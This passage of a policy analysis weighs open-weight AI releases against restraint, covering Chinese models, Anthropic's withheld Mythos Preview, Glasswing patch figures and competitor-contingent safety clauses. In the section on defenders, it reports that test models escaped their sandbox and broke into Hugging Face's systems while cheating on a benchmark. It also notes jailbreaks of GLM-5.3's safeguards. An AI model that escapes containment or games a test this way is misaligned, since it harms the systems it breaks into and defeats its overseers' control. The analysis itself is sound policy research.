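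None of these measures shows how much of the world's AI work Chinese models do. A company that downloads a model once may use it to serve millions of customers, and download counts leave out closed models. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, publishes rankings based on actual use. Longpre and colleagues rejected those rankings because the service has a limited range of users and models and favours models that developers do not sell directly elsewhere. DeepSeek's share of traffic to AI platforms, however, fell from 5.3% to 4.0% in the year to June 2026, according to figures from the web analytics firm Similarweb reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. That measure leaves out everyone who runs DeepSeek's models elsewhere.

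The evidence strongly suggests that Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, though not in AI use as a whole. Evidence that this lead produces political influence is much weaker. Luong's clearest example of influence is technical. DeepSeek's R1 popularised large open models that activate only part of the network for each token, and it helped popularise step-by-step reasoning. Both techniques are now standard in leading models. American developers could use them too, so their spread gave China prestige but no obvious leverage.

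A country can also compete for these users without publishing its most dangerous models. The ten most downloaded recent models in the study by Longpre and colleagues include versions of Qwen and Llama with only 0.5 and 1 billion weights, small enough for a phone. Stanford research cited by Dunnmon in Foreign Affairs in May 2026 found that models on a user's own device could accurately answer 71% of queries in 2025, up from 23% in 2023. Google already competes for these users with its open Gemma models while keeping its strongest models closed. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the Gemma models have had more than 300 million downloads.

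This reply has limits, because DeepSeek-R1, a flagship model at the time, was the most downloaded model in the same study, and Harvey chose Kimi K3 over smaller models. Developers who publish only modest models will probably lose some of the most demanding users. Still, the influence argument justifies a steady supply of ordinary open models much better than it justifies releasing a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks or biology.

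Keeping weights private has not ruined the companies that do it, either. Anthropic's business customers were still paying premium prices in late July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Anthropic is only one company, and the valuation came before Kimi K3, but the example suggests that a developer can attract customers and investors without the influence that comes from open weights.

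### Defenders and researchers

The letter's signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

An incident at Hugging Face that July supports both points. Models that OpenAI, a closed developer, was testing escaped from their isolated environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial closed models, they refused on security grounds. The company then used open models on its own machines to help with the response.

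Hugging Face could study an attack because no one supervised its use of the model, but the same freedom would let someone else plan an attack, so the incident doesn't show which side gains more from open weights. Anthropic disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, and which side gains more probably varies between domains such as software and biology. Closed developers could also have solved Hugging Face's problem by giving verified security teams a version of their models that refuses less.

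Researchers have a more straightforward case, because many experiments require access to the weights, for instance to see how a model changes when part of it is altered. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

These arguments work better against a ban on Chinese models than against American restraint. A ban would take away models that American researchers already use. If an American developer withholds a model comparable to Kimi K3, those researchers can still download Kimi K3. Its availability reduces both the harm and the good that another release would do. People who cite it to argue that an American release would add little danger should therefore expect the release to add little help for defenders too.

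An American model could still be useful if users had more reason to trust it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones. It also cites findings that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others. A hospital or a security team might reasonably refuse to use such a model even if it scored well on benchmarks.

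Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presents widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future that a few companies and governments control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A Chinese open-weight model already provides some of this protection, since no American company can withdraw it. But people who worry about concentrated power may not want to depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish.

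### The charge of self-interest

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to protect itself from competitors. Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Gizmodo reported. In 2026 he extended the charge to the leading closed developers, saying they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* also urges American developers to compete on product quality instead of asking the government to shut out open rivals.

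The charge is plausible. Safety rules can impose fixed expenses that a large company can easily absorb and a startup cannot. Rules that require a developer to monitor users or withdraw a model would exclude open weights altogether. Buyers might then pay considerably more. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that signed the letter, cites an estimate that switching from closed to open models would have saved customers $25 billion in 2025.

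Evidence that closed developers have sought such rules is weaker. PPC Land relays an Axios report in which an anonymous source said that unnamed leading developers or their allies proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban.

The letter's supporters have their own interests. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that Replit, another signatory, builds its services on other companies' models and benefits when they are cheap. OpenAI may want to discourage the government from deciding which models the company can sell. Most arguments on both sides come from parties with a financial interest, which does not by itself discredit them.

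The charge of regulatory capture is strongest when a company asks the government to restrict other developers' models. It poorly explains Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, because Anthropic gave up sales and did not hinder competitors. Companies also have ordinary business reasons to sell access while keeping the weights private, so doing this needs no safety motive.

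The claim that restraint makes a company richer is also hard to reconcile with the argument about influence, because a company that profits from restraint is not making a sacrifice. Both can be true only if the company gains while its country loses, for example because American firms pay high prices for closed models while developers elsewhere build on Qwen. That would give the government a reason to support open models, but it would not show that any particular model is safe to publish.

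### Proposals for American open models

Advocates of American open models mostly want to increase the supply of good ones. The Action Plan proposed making computing power cheaper for startups and academics and helping small businesses adopt open models. Amazon has since released Ergo, a strong American open-weight model, though it is not as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes the case on safety grounds. If the United States abandoned open weights, he argues, less safe Chinese models would spread everywhere. With an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and many safety researchers, the country could instead develop safeguards that are hard to remove and distribute them in its own releases. He proposes three measures:

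- The government would promise to pay developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery.
- Agencies that need to adapt and host their own models would give preference to secure American open ones.
- Closed developers would sell other American companies the right to distil their models.

Safer American models would protect people who want a safe model, but someone who wants to cause harm could still choose the Chinese one. The displacement argument therefore limits the benefits of Hedlin's plan as well as those of restraint. Licensed distillation could also move abilities from closed models into public ones sooner, shortening the lag. Hedlin's safety standards would have to be strict enough to prevent that for dangerous abilities.

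The Manhattan Institute says American open models are weak partly because companies publish them irregularly, so developers who use them cannot plan around the next one. It proposes giving leading developers the exemption from competition law that they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed independent risk evaluations. Jason Hsu, in an article for the Hudson Institute, also calls for a dependable schedule. The schedule could conflict with the evaluations, because a developer that has promised a model by a certain date will be under pressure to pass it.

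Many people who favour open weights accept testing before release. Hedlin and the Manhattan Institute make it a condition of their proposals, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the country needs a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. The industry letter praises rigorous evaluation but does not say that a model must pass it before publication.

Sacks is the main exception. In August he called proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He expects voluntary tests to become compulsory and regulators to then hold open and closed models to the same requirements. Open models could fail because nobody can monitor them centrally or withdraw them after release. His worry about badly designed rules is reasonable, but the best reason to test a model before publishing it is that nobody can withdraw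 it afterwards.

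## The case that holding back still pays

Supporters of restraint usually accept that a rival will publish a comparable model sooner or later. They argue that even a few months' delay gives defenders time to repair their systems, and that a rival's open model tends to match the leader's older models rather than its best. They also expect restraint to slow followers who learn from the leader's public models, and to encourage other developers to take similar care. Most of the evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, because a Chinese open-weight model nearly matched it within five months.

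### What Anthropic withheld, and who received it

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). On April 7 the company announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it generally. The model could find software flaws that attackers can use (vulnerabilities) and write working attacks that use them (exploits). Anthropic expected other developers to have such models before long, and wanted the owners of important software to use this one first.

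Anthropic therefore limited the model to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

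The company gave three examples of flaws that the model had found and maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was 16 years old and was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

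Outside tests broadly support the claim that Claude Mythos Preview was an unusual model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

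Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. If so, attackers could already find many flaws with older models, and withholding Mythos Preview mainly denied them a faster way to exploit what they found.

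Anthropic made models of this class more widely available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The government order described earlier interrupted the rollout, and on June 23 officials were still debating how Anthropic should release the two models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models.

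The strictest restraint therefore lasted about four months from when Anthropic had the model, and two from the announcement. Amodei says the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

### How much defenders repaired

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The company said the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by that date Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 of these flaws to open-source maintainers and could confirm patches for only 97, or about 6%. In June the company extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

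The later figures are harder to interpret because they count different things. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in early November and found 37,966 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added only 15 fixes since September, so the ledger showed about 200 fixes when GLM-5.3, the open model that nearly matched Mythos Preview, became available to download.

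That total, however, includes many flaws that nobody has checked. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a better denominator for the share of flaws patched. It reports 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and 629 confirmed patches by the end of November, or about 12%, which is twice the share in May but still low.

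These counts all leave out the software that Glasswing's largest members own. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without telling anyone, so outsiders can't measure that part of the programme. A company with paid engineers can probably repair its code faster than volunteers can. But the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details.

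On this evidence, defenders used only part of their head start. In Commey's model, early access fails when defenders take too long to start using an AI model. Glasswing's members used theirs immediately, but work then piled up for the people who had to check reports and write patches. Paying for more maintainers might have led to more repairs than several more months of restraint. Users also have to install the patches once they are written.

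The programme may have succeeded despite the low totals, because some flaws matter far more than others. Repairing one that affects most of the world's servers could prevent more harm than repairing a thousand in obscure programs. But nobody can estimate how much harm the programme prevented until Anthropic publishes more about what its partners fixed.

### Whether an open model has caught up

In May 2026 Amodei said that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Anthropic's, and that firms had "roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Counted from May, that period would have ended between November 2026 and May 2027.

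Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and published the weights about two weeks later. In Anthropic's tests, the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That difference is small enough to be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that the models the company had been preparing for "have now arrived" (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts.

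Anthropic has an interest in how people see a competitor's model, but the US government's estimate is similar. The National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in cybersecurity, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Four months before August is April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

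The evidence on complete attacks is less clear. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. On a similar, earlier Irregular benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of its runs, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Three out of thirteen is 23%, and GLM-5.3's rate per run must be lower than that unless it completed those three attacks on every run. The two sets of scenarios may differ, but the comparison suggests that Mythos Preview was still somewhat better at completing attacks.

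An open model has therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, about two months before the earliest date that Amodei's forecast implied. His estimate of the lag was reasonable, since Anthropic had the model in February and Z.ai published a near equal six or seven months later. But he mistakenly treated the whole lag as time that defenders still had in May, when three months of it had already passed. In the formula above, L should be measured from when restraint begins to protect someone, which in this case was the spring. That makes L nearly five months.

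### The gap between the open model and the leader's best

GLM-5.3 made withholding Mythos Preview much less useful, but Anthropic and OpenAI had built stronger models by then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, although the tests were not identical to those for GLM-5.3. A similar gap existed in June, when Z.ai released its previous model, GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing GLM-5.2 in July and judged it about as capable at cyberattack as an Anthropic model from February. AISI put it four to seven months behind the leaders.

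The open models an attacker can download usually match what the leader withheld some months ago. The displacement argument depends on the attacker having an equivalent of whatever the leader withholds, so it usually doesn't apply to the leader's newest model, and publishing those weights would still add danger. If the lag holds steady, restraint delays each new capability by the same few months. A developer can then relax its rules for an old model once a comparable one is public, while keeping them for the new one.

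Some people think a gap of this size makes little difference. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, estimated in April that Chinese models were about six months behind but said the lag did little to reduce the underlying risk, according to Fortune (2026). *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the newsletter Risky Business, agrees with the security agencies of five English-speaking countries that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people.

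The value of a lead over open models probably depends on the kind of attack. In software, a lead of a few months is useful even when both models are dangerous, because a defender with the better model may find a flaw before an attacker with the worse one does. In biology it helps much less, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a program. If an open model can already help someone make a pandemic virus, a better closed model does little to protect anyone. To prevent such an attack, restraint would have to keep that ability out of open models altogether, or at least for years.

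### Slowing followers by withholding access

Restraint would do more if it also delayed the follower, an effect represented by d in the formula. *America First*, an August 2026 Substack essay by mtslive, takes this idea furthest. It starts from two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that the United States can't slow down alone because China would overtake it. The other is that Chinese developers progress largely by copying public American models. If the second belief is right, Chinese developers may be able to keep up with American ones but not pass them. Slowing American models alone might then slow open models everywhere, without a treaty.

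The essay presents this as speculation that is not especially well grounded in evidence. Its support is mostly social media posts, including researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what explains Kimi K3's abilities. The essay calls for measurements of how much of each foreign release derives from public American models.

Keeping weights private is not enough for this argument to work, because followers could still distil the models. American developers would have to withhold their new models from the public, and so give up most of the revenue. They would also have to act together. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, both it and OpenAI kept selling other models, and a follower could have learned from any of those.

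The effect also shrinks as followers innovate for themselves, and the essay acknowledges that Chinese developers have pioneered techniques that American ones now use. Suppose that 40% of a follower's progress depends on new public American models. If none appeared for six months, the follower would make only 3.6 months of its usual progress and so lose 2.4 months. If the share were 10%, it would lose about 18 days. These figures overstate the loss, because a follower that is several months behind can keep learning from models already on sale until it catches up with them.

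GLM-5.3 doesn't fit a strong version of the theory well. It nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, although Anthropic had never offered Mythos Preview to the public. Z.ai may have learned something from Fable 5, which went on sale two months before GLM-5.3 was announced, but it could also have made most of the progress on its own or with help from weaker models.

The author suggests that American developers could keep their lead by continuing to advance internally while releasing new abilities more slowly. That would reduce misuse by customers and downloaders. Advocates of pacing want to give alignment research time to catch up, but slower releases would help much less with that, because the most capable models would still exist inside the companies. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

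### Setting an example

Restraint might also spread because other developers copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. Amodei admits that a company has more influence when it leads the field, but that its lead also speeds everyone up.

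OpenAI provided an early test in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it first published only a small version, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Online commenters compared the announcement of Mythos Preview with this episode (InfoQ, 2026).

Others replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a version in June 2019 and decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a version they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that some other developers had adopted staged releases.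 So OpenAI's example persuaded some developers, but one group that disagreed was enough to make a comparable model public. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests that the Brown release had done little harm.

Z.ai's delay in August 2026 is more relevant to this dispute, because Z.ai is a Chinese company that publishes its strongest models. It spent two weeks evaluating GLM-5.3's safety with vetted security partners before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

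The arrangement resembled a very short version of Glasswing, and Z.ai may have copied the idea. It might also have wanted to reassure regulators or advertise the model's power. Two weeks gave defenders little time, and Irregular found that the published model refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests. Glasswing's example seems to have influenced how Z.ai released its model more than whether it released it.

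American companies show more signs of converging. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models best at hacking. Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, later called for similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits Amodei's theory, though government pressure and fear of lawsuits could have produced the same result.

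### Anthropic's position on open weights

On July 27, three days after Nvidia's chief executive shared the industry letter, Amodei published a statement on behalf of Anthropic. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or extreme repression. He writes that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks these risks may be greater with open weights than with closed ones.

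Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would protect AI companies from competition, he argues, without stopping criminals. He proposes three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
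- Governments should require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

Controls on chips and distillation are meant to lengthen the lag in the formula, while global testing could stop a rival from publishing a dangerous model. None of these measures requires Anthropic to withhold a model that passes the tests. Holding back a model also does little about Amodei's main fear, unless it denies the other government something it could have copied.

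Anthropic would profit from much of this programme because it sells closed models, and the limits on chips and distillation would slow competitors that give similar models away. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse the company of disparaging open models to protect its business. Even Glasswing had a commercial side, since it introduced large companies to a model that would cost them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ended. However, the testing rule would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

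## The case for holding back only if others do

A position between these two is that a developer should hold back if its main rivals do the same. This suits the assurance game described earlier, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it. Several developers have included competitor-contingent commitments in their safety policies, which are promises that bind a developer only if its relevant rivals also hold back. How much such a promise still restrains a developer once a Chinese company publishes a comparable model depends largely on its wording.

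### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy set the safeguards required at each level of model ability. In the May 2025 version, for example, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science education obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. A model that crossed it needed safeguards called ASL-3, which protect against misuse of the hosted model and theft of the weights.

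Anthropic promised that if it could not put these safeguards in place immediately, it would first take interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were inadequate, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the original until the security standard was in place.

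A footnote made an exception to what many people took as a promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, which is the marginal-risk argument. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Williams and Freund trace the broader wording to the second version.

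A Chinese open-weight model above the threshold would probably have met the terms of that footnote. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that a model with public weights might be unable to pass its misuse tests, because users can easily train the safeguards away. So Anthropic could also have set aside the old promise in response to a rival's release, although it would have had to say openly that it was using the exception.

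### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic justified this by citing a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from joint caution but anyone who is cautious alone loses. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

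Williams and Freund report a second reason, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, has explained it at length. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause if it concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold. This gave the company an incentive not to reach that conclusion, which could have misled the public about the risk.

The collective-action argument is stronger for training than for release. A developer that stops training falls behind, whereas one that withholds a finished model can keep doing research and build the next one, as Anthropic did after withholding Claude Mythos Preview. The developer that withholds a model loses revenue and some influence but keeps its place at the frontier, at least for a while. A good reason to pause training only if others do therefore does not necessarily justify applying the same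 condition to withholding a dangerous model.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons and publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. It now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

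Anthropic can still cite a rival's release, such as a comparable Chinese open model, to justify its own, but it must make that argument publicly. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must publish a comparison of its abilities and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

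### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on December 2, and that version's table of commitments is unchanged from version 3.0.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
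| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which is a very high bar. In version 3.0, such a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the company could observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because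 of automated research, with the trend seeming likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold one.

Being excellent at cyberattacks isn't enough for a model to meet this definition, so Appendix A did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. But the threshold is no longer far off. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

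The appendix doesn't define "competitor", but in practice its promises to delay depend on which developers have a highly capable model or will have one soon. A Chinese company that met this test would count, whether or not it published its weights. The appendix doesn't define "soon" either. With a Chinese developer six months behind, Anthropic would be bound to delay if "soon" meant three months, but not if it meant a year.

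Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads also applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The duty ends more easily, as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A highly capable Chinese open model would end it immediately.

Such a release would almost certainly cancel the promise to match careful competitors too. For models at this level, Anthropic's standard requires a strong argument that the model does not make any users, even those backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that has published the weights cannot make that argument, because those states can download the model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic wrote the promise to apply only if *all* relevant competitors meet the standard, so one Chinese developer that published its weights would release Anthropic from its duty to match OpenAI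 and Google, even if both were very careful.

The promise to adopt better safeguards would still apply. If Z.ai found a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data without making the model less useful, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match it, but would not have to delay anything in the meantime.

These promises leave out the case that matters most here, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a statement that Anthropic might still hold back in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover, and would "strongly consider" a pause. The statement gives some indication of the company's intentions but commits it to little.

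The appendix also leaves out how much harm restraint would still prevent. In the earlier worked example, holding back was worthwhile even if the rival published on the first day, as long as holding back still prevented more than a fifth of the monthly harm. But Anthropic would be free of its promises in that case, because they depend on its lead and on its competitors' conduct.

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

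OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 approached the problem from the other direction. It set out safeguards for models with "High" or "Critical" abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and then allowed OpenAI to adjust them if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival's system has changed the risks.
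- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A Chinese open release could trigger this clause more easily than almost any other event. GLM-5.3 would have been a plausible candidate because it nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits and refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. Confirmation would be fairly simple, since OpenAI could download the model and test it. The fourth condition would hardly constrain OpenAI, because almost any filter on a hosted service is more protective than safeguards that users can remove.

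Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk. This condition corresponds to s in the formula, the share of the harm that restraint still avoids after a rival publishes. Weaker safeguards might add little danger if OpenAI's model were no better than the Chinese one, but they would probably add a good deal if it were several months ahead, as GPT-6 Astra seemed to be of GLM-5.3, and the clause would then not permit them. OpenAI's wording reflects marginal risk better than Anthropic's on this point, although OpenAI judges the risk of its own product.

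In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, on the grounds that they achieve much less if only one developer adopts them. The company added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. An unprotected Chinese release would therefore give Google DeepMind a reason to do less, and the passage attached no conditions like OpenAI's to doing so.

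Meta's framework of the same month had a similar effect without a separate clause about rivals. Meta set its highest risk threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Once a comparable model is available for download, a new one no longer uniquely enables the attack, so a rival's release could move a model below the threshold without Meta needing to announce an exception.

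### How relative standards slide

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. The following example shows when such a promise works. Suppose that two developers, A and B, score their safeguards by the percentage of harmful requests they stop, and each promises that its next model will score 2 points higher than the other's last release. Because safeguards are expensive and annoy customers, each developer does only what its promise requires. B's last model scored 80.

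| | A's release | B's release | A's next | B's next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each scores the other correctly | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Each scores the other 5 points too low | 77 | 74 | 71 | 68 |
| The same error, with a fixed minimum of 75 | 77 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Each need only beat an open model that scores 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If both developers measure accurately, standards rise, because each has to outdo the other. Standards can fall when the developers misjudge each other. A developer hears about a rival's public failures but can't see its internal monitoring, so it may well underestimate how careful the rival is. In the second row, A believes that B's safeguards score 75 and releases at 77. B then believes that A's score 72 and releases at 74. Each release is 3 points weaker than the one before, and after ten of them the score is 50, even though both companies believe they have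 kept their word.

Standards therefore fall if the promised margin is smaller than the error, and otherwise hold or rise. A fixed minimum stops the fall at a known point, whatever the companies believe about each other. Anthropic's unconditional ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons are such a minimum.

An open-weight model's safeguards score only 10 because users can remove them. If each developer may compare itself with the least careful rival, both developers' scores can fall from the eighties to 12 as soon as such a model is released, rather than gradually. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would probably prevent most of that drop for a model well ahead of the open one. Without such a condition or a fixed minimum, being "safer than the competition" requires very little once one competitor has published its weights.

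Danger can also grow while the score stays the same. At a score of 80, a fifth of harmful requests succeed. If the next generation of models can do twice as much damage and still scores 80, the expected damage doubles, even though neither company has weakened its safeguards or broken its promise.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's plan

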